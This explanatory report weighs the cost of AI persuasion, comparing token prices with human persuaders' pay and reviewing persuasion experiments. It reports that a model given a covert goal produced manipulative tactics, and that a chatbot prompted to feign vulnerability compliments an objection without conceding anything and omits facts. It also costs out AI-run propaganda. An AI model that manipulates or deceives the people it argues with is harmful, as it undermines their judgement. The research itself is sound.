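# Why language models can afford to argue in good faith: what persuasion costs when someone else pays for the compute

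## The argument, and what a debate costs a person

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue with a person in writing on almost any subject, for as long as the person keeps replying. In experiments, these conversations measurably change people's opinions. One possible explanation is that a patient, complete answer takes a person considerable effort, while a model needs only a little computing, paid for by the company or campaign that runs it. To judge this explanation, we need to know how much effort arguing takes a person.

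Suppose a stranger posts five claims about the measles vaccine in a parents' group on a social network: that it causes autism, that measles was disappearing before the vaccine came, that catching the disease gives better immunity, that most people in a recent outbreak had been vaccinated, and that nobody can sue the manufacturers. A nurse in the group reads the post at eight in the evening and knows enough to answer it. The autism claim is false. The others are harder to answer because each may be partly true. In the United States, measles deaths had fallen a long way before the vaccine arrived in 1963, though cases had not. Infection does leave lasting immunity, but a person has to go through measles to get it. Where nearly everyone is vaccinated, vaccinated people can make up a large share of the few cases that occur, even if the vaccine works well. And American law does send injury claims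 to a compensation programme before they can go to court. A full answer has to address each claim, with sources, and say where the stranger is right.

At twenty minutes a claim, that takes an hour and forty minutes, while the post took perhaps two minutes. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. His adage is a rule of thumb, and for the nurse the ratio is closer to fifty than to ten. Her work may not end when she presses send, because the stranger can post five more claims (a tactic debaters call the Gish gallop) or keep politely asking for evidence she has already given.

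In interviews for *US Physicians’ and Nurses’ Motivations, Barriers, and Recommendations for Correcting Health Misinformation*, nine of 15 physicians and three of 15 nurses said that people in their professions may lack the time to correct falsehoods on social media. More of them, ten physicians and seven nurses, mentioned discouragement when corrections have no visible effect. One physician likened it to "fighting an endless battle." Thirty interviews are too few to establish how common the feeling is, but they suggest that correcting falsehoods can discourage people as well as take up their time.

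Arguing may also make a person angry. Choi (2026), in *Angry but Accurate*, used an automatic classifier to sort 264,737 tweets from 2020 and 2021 into those supporting and those opposing false claims about COVID-19, and found more sadness, anger and disgust in the opposing tweets. The difference is small. In a random pair with one tweet from each group, the opposing tweet scores higher on anger about 55 times in 100. The tweets also can't show how arguing affected anyone, since the people correcting false claims may have been angry already or may have exaggerated their anger for the audience. The study is weak evidence that correcting others makes a person angrier, and better evidence that people who do it are on average a little less calm than those they correct.

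The risk to a person's standing is harder to measure. *Online Silence*, a review written for the journal *Internet Research*, lists reasons why people don't correct falsehoods they recognise, including fear of being attacked, making a bad impression, damaging a friendship or embarrassing whoever posted the falsehood. The review draws heavily on studies of workplaces and classrooms and offers these reasons as hypotheses, but some of the parallels are striking. Airline crew members hesitate to speak up about safety because they want to stay on good terms with the team, and first officers worry that captains will see them as troublemakers. The nurse has no friendship with the stranger to lose, but other parents are reading, so she could still make a bad impression. She also has an early shift and children who want to spend time with her that evening.

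Most people in her position say nothing. *Online Silence* cites a survey in which almost 80% of British social media users had never told someone who shared false news that it was false or exaggerated. In another survey it cites, about 35% of Americans who noticed misinformation about COVID-19 said they had corrected someone. In *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation*, King reports a survey of more than 1,000 American users, who thought others should put more effort into countering falsehoods than they put in themselves. They were also less likely to step in with a stranger than with a friend or relative. In *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*, a Malaysian study, many respondents said they stayed out because they wanted to avoid conflict and thought correcting people was futile.

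Silence is the shortcut that takes the least effort. Mockery takes a little more and may earn some applause. A subtler way to save effort is to answer only the weakest point, which Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, distinguish from distorting an opponent's view. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, call this the weak man. The arguer picks the worst of the opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, then implies something larger about the opponent's case or competence. The nurse could demolish the autism claim in ten minutes, add that the rest is of the same quality, and go to bed. Everything she said about autism would be true, but on Aikin and Casey's account the move would still be a fallacy, because it closes the argument too early and paints the other side as not worth hearing. She would do nothing wrong if she answered the autism claim and promised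 to answer the rest tomorrow.

### Good faith, persuasion and manipulation

Arguing in good faith here means using accurate evidence, answering what the other person actually said, conceding what is right, and staying open to correction. These criteria describe conduct because nobody can determine a chatbot's motives by reading its replies. Readers can check a transcript for the first three, but they can see openness to correction only if somebody offers a good correction. Politeness is not required, so an angry tweet can meet all four criteria, while someone who courteously asks for the same evidence six times meets hardly any.

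Persuasion is wider and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, divides it by method. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the aim and uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices.

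Philosophers have had trouble defining manipulation precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the main accounts and the cases that cause problems for them. If manipulation means influence that bypasses reason, a subliminal advertisement counts, but on a loose reading so does dressing up for a job interview. If it means trickery, the definition covers Iago's treatment of Othello but leaves out peer pressure. Some writers therefore also count pressure short of coercion, such as nagging and emotional blackmail, though most of them use this account to explain only some manipulation.

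Selective truth is the awkward case for a language model that argues. A speaker can state only accurate facts and leave out those that would hurt their argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that choosing which accurate information to present might itself be manipulative. Such a speaker meets the good-faith standard for accuracy but may well fail the one for concession. Barristers do this as part of their job, but the jury knows whom they represent and also hears from the other side.

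### The argument from cost

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, and developers measure and price the use of their models in tokens. Inference is the computing that a trained model uses to read a conversation and write its reply. Many models now use extra inference on intermediate steps before the final answer, so two replies of equal length can differ a good deal in cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with large gains on complex problems. The deployer is the company, campaign or person that puts a model in front of users, instructs it and pays for its computing. The system prompt is the set of instructions that applies to every conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

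With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Another reply costs almost nothing.
2. The model does not tire or lose its temper.
3. The model loses no standing by engaging with a poor argument or by conceding a good one.
4. Someone else, the deployer, pays for the computing, so the model has no need to ration its effort.

Therefore a language model can afford to answer every point in full.

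The conclusion seems hard to resist in the case of the parents' group. A chatbot could respond to all five claims, making the same concessions, before the nurse had found her first source, and then do it again for the next stranger. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inference cost about five cents per conversation.

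The premise about who pays is odd because the nurse both decides how much effort to spend and spends it, while with a chatbot those roles are separate. The deployer gets the bill, and may well care about it once there are millions of conversations. It can ask for short answers, choose a cheaper model or cut a conversation off. So effort may still be rationed, but by somebody outside the conversation.

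Low token prices also don't guarantee that a model will argue in good faith, because they make a Gish gallop or a week of nagging as affordable as a careful concession. Akbulut and colleagues gave the same model two kinds of system prompt, each with a covert goal. One told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. The other didn't, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The model did produce manipulative behaviour when instructed to.

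Chen and colleagues prompted a Claude model to win participants over to a policy of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that public colleges charge state residents. The prompts told it to anticipate and address counter-arguments, which is part of arguing in good faith, but also to build rapport through vulnerability, which a chatbot does not have. In a sample conversation, a participant objects that places and money should go first to citizens and legal residents. The chatbot calls this "a really fair point", then replies that many of these students grew up in the state and that their families often pay local taxes. The reply addresses the objection but, despite the compliment, concedes nothing. The chatbot is patient and responsive, but not accurate enough. A few turns later it writes that legal status depends on sponsorship by an employer, which leaves out family sponsorship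 and asylum.

Some points don't deserve a full answer, even when one is easy to give. Aikin and Casey describe "iron manning", or improving an opponent's bad argument before replying to it, and list conditions under which this is a mistake. Two of these conditions concern saving effort. Either the argument is unlikely to prove relevant or sound, or a proper reply would take more time than there is. An arguer that doesn't tire and can reply with little effort can mostly disregard those. But replying is also a mistake when the attention encourages more bad arguments, and Aikin and Casey apply that condition even where time and energy are plentiful. The same goes for a charitable reconstruction that makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. If the nurse had already refuted what the stranger wrote, a chatbot that then defended a better version of it would be unfair to her.

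### How researchers measure persuasion

Some AI companies have tested their models by asking people how persuasive the models' arguments seem. Chen and colleagues object that such ratings rarely track actual changes of mind. The better method is to randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group. The groups then start out alike on average, so any difference in their later opinions beyond what chance would produce comes from talking to the persuasive chatbot.

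What a persuasion experiment measures depends on what its control group does. Chen and colleagues showed their control group an unrelated video, so their result captures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. If the control group instead chats with the model about a neutral subject, the comparison excludes any effect of simply chatting with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static cards that also favored one side, so their comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

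Results are reported in several units, which are easy to confuse. In the first of their two experiments, with 5,198 participants, Chen and colleagues averaged three questions on a five-point scale and found that the chatbot moved opinion on a tuition policy by 0.36 points immediately and by 0.21 points five weeks later. A video of a teacher arguing for the same policy did about as well, at 0.35 and 0.20. The researchers also counted how many people supported the policy at all. That share rose by about 13 percentage points at first, of which about 5 remained after a month. So a little over half of the effect lasted on the five-point scale and about two fifths in the share of supporters, partly because the average included two other questions.

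A percentage point is also different from a point on a scale of 0 to 100. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 models and moved about 10 points on such a scale, compared with a control group. This could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a long way, but it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

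To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. On the 100-point scale, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25, but only 0.25 if opinion is more divided and the standard deviation is 40.

All these figures describe people who were already in the conversation, usually because a researcher had paid them to take part. In a 1992 book on mass opinion, the political scientist John Zaller distinguished two steps that such experiments do not separate: a person must receive a message before accepting it. Chen and colleagues build their framework on that distinction. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the effect on those who do. If a chatbot raises support by 5 percentage points among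 the people who talk to it, and one voter in a hundred does, support across the electorate rises by 0.05 points. Simon considers getting someone's attention the difficult part and persuasiveness the "easy" one. The four premises about cost concern only acceptance, or what a model can do once somebody is reading.

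## What one conversation costs a person and a model

Wages and token prices are both public, so anyone can check the premise that another reply costs almost nothing. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the two for propagandists who post on social media. Prices have changed a lot since then, but the method still works.

Musser starts with an operation in which people write everything. Each post costs the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts the writer finishes in an hour. According to job advertisements and press reports, nearly all about Russian operations, writers earn between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and finish between 5 and 25 posts in that time. Musser draws values at random from those ranges and gets an expected cost of about $0.44 a post. Generating a post of about 40 tokens with a model cost roughly one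 cent at 2023 prices, so a model that posted without supervision would cost about a fortieth as much as a person.

In 2023 Musser doubted that many propagandists would leave a model unsupervised, and thought they would more likely have a person read each draft and discard the bad ones. Two more quantities describe this arrangement. The speed-up, α, is how many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post, so reviewing one draft costs w/(αL) in wages. The share of drafts good enough to use is p. If only half are usable, each finished post takes two drafts, which is why the cost per draft has to be divided by p. Reviewing is cheaper than writing when

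(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Suppose writing a post costs 44 cents and α is 6, the middle of Musser's range of 2 to 10. Reviewing a draft then costs a sixth as much in wages, about 7 cents, plus 1 cent in computing. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs about 11 cents. Reviewing breaks even when roughly one draft in five is usable. Musser averages over the full ranges and puts the threshold at one in four.

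Free computing would lower the 11 cents only to about 10. Most of the cost is labour, because a person still has to read every draft, including the rejected ones. If we ignore the cost of computing, the condition simplifies to α > 1/p, so the speed-up must exceed the number of drafts needed to get a usable one.

### Pricing a whole conversation

A conversation is harder to price than a post because the model processes the transcript again each time it replies. The deployer pays for the tokens the model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). OpenAI charges a separate rate for each.

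Take a conversation of n turns, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. Let S be the length of the system prompt, u the length of a user's message and r the length of a reply, all in tokens. The model writes nr tokens in total. On the first turn it reads S + u. On the second it reads the system prompt, two user messages and its own first reply, or S + 2u + r. Each later turn adds another u and another r, so over the whole conversation

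tokens read = nS + u·n(n+1)/2 + r·n(n−1)/2

The two fractions are the sums 1 + 2 + … + n and 1 + 2 + … + (n−1).

Realistic values for n and r come from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which models and people argued about British policy with paid participants. The median conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes, and the models' replies averaged 294 words, or about 392 tokens. If each user message is 40 tokens (about 30 words) and the system prompt is 500, the model writes 6 × 392 = 2,352 tokens over the conversation. It reads 9,720 tokens, of which 3,000 are the system prompt, 840 are the user's messages, and the largest share, 5,880, is its own earlier replies.

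In late November 2026, OpenAI listed its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the company's strongest generally available model. At those rates, the input costs 7.8 cents and the output 9.4 cents, about 17 cents in all. With GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI listed at $0.10 and $0.50, the total would be a fifth of a cent. The token counts are approximate because models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, which would raise the 17 cents to as much as 23.

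Hackenburg and colleagues paid competitive debaters £30 an hour and professional canvassers £140, so 14 minutes cost £7 for a debater and about £33 for a canvasser. Even if a pound were worth only a dollar, the debater would cost 40 times as much as the frontier model and more than 3,000 times as much as Luna. The nurse's hour and forty minutes in the parents' group is unpaid, but would be worth £50 at the debater's rate.

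These people are well paid, however. At the wages Musser found for Russian propagandists, 14 minutes of work costs between 33 cents and $2.22. A frontier model is still cheaper than the lowest-paid propagandists, but only by about half.

The model's figure also excludes the cost of having someone check its replies before they go out. Six replies of 294 words take a person a little over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At the debater's wage that is about £3.70, more than 20 times the cost of the inference, without counting time to look anything up. Musser's reviewer is therefore still the main expense, and the deployer gets the full saving only by going without one, which leaves nobody to catch a mistake like the one about employer sponsorship in Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment.

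### What raises and lowers the bill

The 17 cents covers only the replies that the user sees. Providers also charge the output rate for a model's hidden intermediate reasoning. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to send each request to the cheapest suitable model, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano wrote an average of 272 tokens per request, 206 of them hidden. With the same proportion of hidden text, the six-turn conversation would cost 47 cents on a frontier model. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning took a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated text in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. At that share, the conversation would cost about $1.85. Benchmarks tend to pair hard problems with short answers, so a political conversation would probably cost closer to 47 cents, but neither study measured one.

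Reasoning also makes costs hard to predict. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave 30 problems from a mathematics competition to several models. Claude Fable 5 solved all of them at a median cost of 10 cents, but one problem cost $1.99. Requests to turn its reasoning off returned an error. Moon also cites earlier research in which the model with the lower token price cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons. A deployer has to run some conversations to find out what one will cost.

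Checking facts can cost more than stating them. OpenAI charges one cent per web search, plus the input price of the text it returns. If that text is 8,000 tokens, the fixed amount OpenAI bills per search on two of its older models, each search costs about 7 cents. Searching before every reply then adds 44 cents to the conversation, or $1.40 if the results stay in the transcript and the model rereads them on every later turn. Speech costs another five cents a minute, or 70 cents for 14 minutes, and OpenAI bills separately for the text model behind the voice.

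The formula matters most for long conversations, because the total input grows with the square of the number of turns. Sixty turns would cost $7.32, which is 43 times the cost of six. Very long prompts may also carry a surcharge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for an earlier flagship model, the input price doubles once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A conversation like this one would reach that length at around its 630th turn.

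Caching removes most of this growth. The provider stores the transcript in processed form, so the model doesn't have to process it again on each turn. For GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a million tokens for half an hour costs $10, slightly more than reading them normally, but reading them again costs only $0.40. In the six-turn conversation, 7,020 of the 9,720 tokens read are repeats, and caching all of them would cut the bill from 17 cents to 12. In the sixty-turn conversation, which could take an afternoon, it would cut the bill from $7.32 to $1.51. Anthropic says its standard five-minute cache pays for itself after a single reuse, and turns in a 14-minute conversation come a little over two minutes apart, so the cache would usually last until the next turn.

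A smaller model saves far more than caching, though its price tells the deployer nothing about how well it argues.

| Conversation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Six turns, GPT-6 Luna | $0.002 |
| Six turns, GPT-6.2 Astra with caching | $0.12 |
| Six turns, GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.17 |
| The same, with three quarters of the output hidden | $0.47 |
| The same, with a web search before each reply but no reasoning | $0.62 |
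| The same, spoken for 14 minutes, with no reasoning or search | $0.87 |
| The same, in text, with 94.7% of the output hidden | $1.85 |
| 14 minutes of a debater | £7 |
| 14 minutes of a canvasser | £33 |

If the model uses heavy reasoning, searches before every reply and speaks aloud, the conversation costs about $3. That is less than half the debater's pay, but more than any of Musser's propagandists would have earned in the same time, so a model with all these extras can cost more than the cheapest human labour.

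### How prices have moved

By Musser's account, OpenAI charged the equivalent of $60 per million tokens in 2023 for GPT-4, then its most powerful model. Its best model in late 2026 costs $40 per million output tokens, only a third less. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen much further. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts it below $1.50 by early 2025, a drop of more than 40-fold in two years. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

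The decline seems to have slowed since. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score estimated from benchmark results to track the price of a token at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly over the same months, so the whole decline came from better models going on sale at about the old prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini came out. Zhu finds no decline between January and July 2026.

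Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for models using more tokens than before. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, far faster than Zhu's 40%, which is a factor of less than two. But their main estimate follows only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, while Zhu's index covers all benchmarked models on sale, and the two periods only partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

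Du (2026) reports a similar split between cheap and expensive models in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Input prices for models below $0.50 per million tokens halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for those above $5 followed no steady trend. This evidence is weaker because Du grouped the models partly by price, so a model that gets cheaper can drop out of its group, and because the fitted curve explains only about a fifth of the variation even among the cheap models.

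Frontier prices fell in the autumn of 2026, after Zhu's data end. In September OpenAI was charging $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's page lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.1. Their successors each cost a fifth less, which cut the price of the six-turn conversation from 21 cents to 17.

How much a deployer can expect to pay next year therefore depends on how well it needs a model to argue. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that, in general, new and harder tasks may need a lot of inference at first, but the cost of any fixed level of capability then falls fast. If today's models already argue well enough for a campaign's purposes, the campaign should be able to buy the same quality for less. A campaign that always wants the newest model, reasoning at length, may pay more.

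### Fixed costs and list prices

All the model costs given so far are marginal, meaning they cover one more conversation with a model that already exists. Building the model adds a large fixed cost. Du gives training costs of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Spreading $340 million over a billion conversations adds 34 cents to each, twice the inference cost of the six-turn example. If there are only ten million conversations, it adds $34 to each, which makes the model more expensive than the debater.

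Most deployers never face that choice, because they rent a model whose developer has already paid for the training. The developer apparently passes on only part of that cost in its prices. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher inference price, though with so few models the result is only borderline significant.

Musser calculated when a propagandist would save money by paying a model's fixed cost directly. Replacing a human writer with an unsupervised model saves about 43 cents a post, so spending $600 to adapt an existing open model would pay off after about 1,400 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would take 10.7 million posts to pay off. If people still review the drafts, the better model saves only some of the reviewers' time, so training from scratch beats the $600 option only beyond 410 million posts. Even a government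 would rarely have reason to train its own model for propaganda.

People have fixed costs as well. Hackenburg and colleagues paid each debater £240 for about eight hours of research. The debaters averaged 18 conversations each, so the research added about £13 to every conversation, nearly twice the cost of the 14 minutes spent talking. If each debater held 1,000 conversations, the research would add only 24p to each, but that would take almost six weeks of full-time arguing with no gaps. A model can hold 1,000 conversations at once and spread the cost of its preparation, whether training or a carefully tested system prompt, over all of them. Comparing hourly wages with token prices leaves out this advantage.

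List prices are also an imperfect guide to what anyone pays. Zhu points out that large customers may negotiate discounts that aren't public. When a company runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the relevant cost is what the company spends on computing, which may be well below the list price or above it.

Du argues that the cost of running reasoning models has been well below the price charged for them. OpenAI's o1 sold for $15 per million input tokens when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55, and Du reasons that no firm could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. But DeepSeek may not have been making a profit. *AI Token Futures Market* argues that providers with spare capacity sell inference below marginal cost to win customers. If DeepSeek did so, R1's price is weak evidence of what reasoning costs.

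Open models, which anyone may download and run, are a better guide to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition among the companies hosting them to keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. Prices for closed models fell slightly faster than prices for open ones, which suggests that part of the decline came from shrinking profit margins. Margins could widen again. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that providers' costs for a very large model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but that providers won't pass all of the saving on to business customers.

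Even if list prices covered only a tenth of the real cost of computing, the plain six-turn conversation would cost about $1.72, no more than a quarter of the debater's pay. Inference still wouldn't be the largest expense, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people they were trying to persuade about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes.

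## What longer and faster replies gain

The six-turn conversation that costs 17 cents comes from experiments comparing language models with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four of these between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after arguing about it by text. Nobody told them whether they were arguing with a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the models to persuade with facts and evidence.

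To find strong opponents for the AI, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue about. The third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters could also earn a bonus on every conversation that grew with their success relative to AI.

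| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Canvassers | £140 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average, more than the best individual human debater, whose estimated effect was 9.9 points. Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

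The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, though they were paid almost six times as much. They presumably do most of their work by talking, so a text chat may have kept them from using all their skill. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the persuaders were strangers to the people they argued with, and that a friend or a family doctor might do better.

### Slowing the model down

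The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's 294-word replies took less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a single reply of that length would take more than eight minutes, and six would take 52 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to close the gap by coaching the human debaters. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made about 54% more factual claims. Their effect on opinion rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters in the same experiment.

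The researchers then gave the model a target of about 51 words a reply and made it wait 92 seconds on average before sending. Models follow word limits only loosely, so each day the researchers compared the model's running average reply length with the debaters' and adjusted the next day's target to correct the difference. The model's replies averaged 55 words.

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. This is the best evidence that throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, explains why AI beats experts. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since the human persuaders did no worse in their later conversations. Both versions of the model averaged about six and a half turns, so the unrestricted one didn't win by keeping people talking for longer.

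The restricted model wrote over 80% less but lost only 4.2 points, or about 30% of its effect, and was still as persuasive as a coached champion. At the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra, the short version of the conversation would cost about 6 cents instead of 17, so the extra 4.2 points would cost about 11 cents. A debater would need 52 minutes just to write replies as long as the unrestricted model's, which comes to £26 in wages.

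The test has two weaknesses. It changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributes, and its rules slowed the people down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words in a few seconds. Those paragraphs would fit the conversation less well than a model's reply, but part of AI's lead in these experiments comes from typing speed.

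### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the extra text works because it contains more facts. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation, which this report calls claim density. The unrestricted model made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted model about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat.

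Across 13 experimental conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, a line fitted to the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average shift in opinion (R² = 0.89). The line uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

The R² of 0.89 is for 13 averages, so it is little help in predicting which individuals will change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't assign the number of claims at random. Conversations with more claims are longer, and a persuader who makes many claims may be better informed or better at choosing examples. They checked whether length explained the result and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total, with an R² of 0.75, which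 is some evidence against the idea that facts persuade because they are true.

The tie between the restricted model and the coached debaters doesn't fit the pattern very well either. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The restricted model made about 12, so it should have won comfortably if only the number of claims mattered. When the researchers included the restricted model and compared people with AI at an equal number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, just short of statistical significance. Good debaters probably persuade more with each claim, and AI compensates by making more of them.

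If more claims do cause more persuasion, they could do so in at least three ways. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. In the parents' group, one mother may care only about whether she could sue the manufacturer, which an answer to all five claims would address but an answer to only the weakest would not. Or readers may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate these three explanations. They also suggest that long, fast messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections.

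If people are persuaded by the one point that concerns them, a patient human who first asked what it was could do as well with two claims as a model with 37. If they are persuaded by the number of arguments, a Gish gallop (many weak arguments in quick succession) would work as well as a careful answer.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides better evidence that information itself persuades. It is apparently the 19-model study that Simon summarised with a lower count of participants, and it covered 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight system prompts to each conversation. A prompt that only instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Others recommended a technique from research on persuasion, such as telling stories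 or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, which instructed the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

Across the eight prompts, the researchers found about 0.3 points more persuasion for each extra claim. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had already trained extensively. Because the prompts were assigned randomly, something about the information prompt must have caused the extra persuasion. The cause could still be something other than the number of facts, since a model that concentrates on evidence probably also changes its tone and the structure of its arguments.

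Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same information prompt, word for word, in an American experiment and found no overall advantage (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). On immigration, the prompt raised support for the chatbot's position by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. With GPT-4.1, the information prompt was clearly worse, at 12.7 points compared with 17.1 over the two issues. Two issues are a small sample compared with 707, and these models may already have used plenty of facts without being told to. Still, a campaign can't assume that asking for more facts will make its chosen model more persuasive on its issue.

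### What else a deployer can buy

A new system prompt costs almost nothing. Other ways of making a model more persuasive cost more, and the *Levers* experiments give a rough idea of how much they help.

A larger model helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing adds 1.6 points. Among models that companies had prepared for public use, they found no reliable effect of size, probably because the companies had trained them so differently. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers take to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

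Personalisation adds less than its reputation suggests. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added an average of 0.4 points to the 8.5 the models achieved without it. A model that responds to what a person says is already adapting to them, which may leave little for demographic data to add.

The researchers also had models write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, while a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 on average for the commercial models, perhaps because their 12 candidates were too much alike. Since the deployer pays for all 12, the method would add about a dollar to the cost of a six-turn conversation with GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting the second model. Letting the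 model write at length was a much better bargain, adding four points for 11 cents.

The same method costs much less with a small model. It made an open model with eight billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a cheap model's arguments needn't be weak, though these experiments didn't include the cheapest commercial models of late 2026.

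### A conversation or a text

A text is even cheaper than a conversation, because the deployer pays to write it only once. At Astra's prices, a 200-word text costs about one cent, however many people read it, while talking to 100,000 people at 17 cents each costs $17,000. With GPT-6 Luna, those conversations would cost about $200. If a text persuaded just as well, there would be no point in answering people individually, at least for persuasion.

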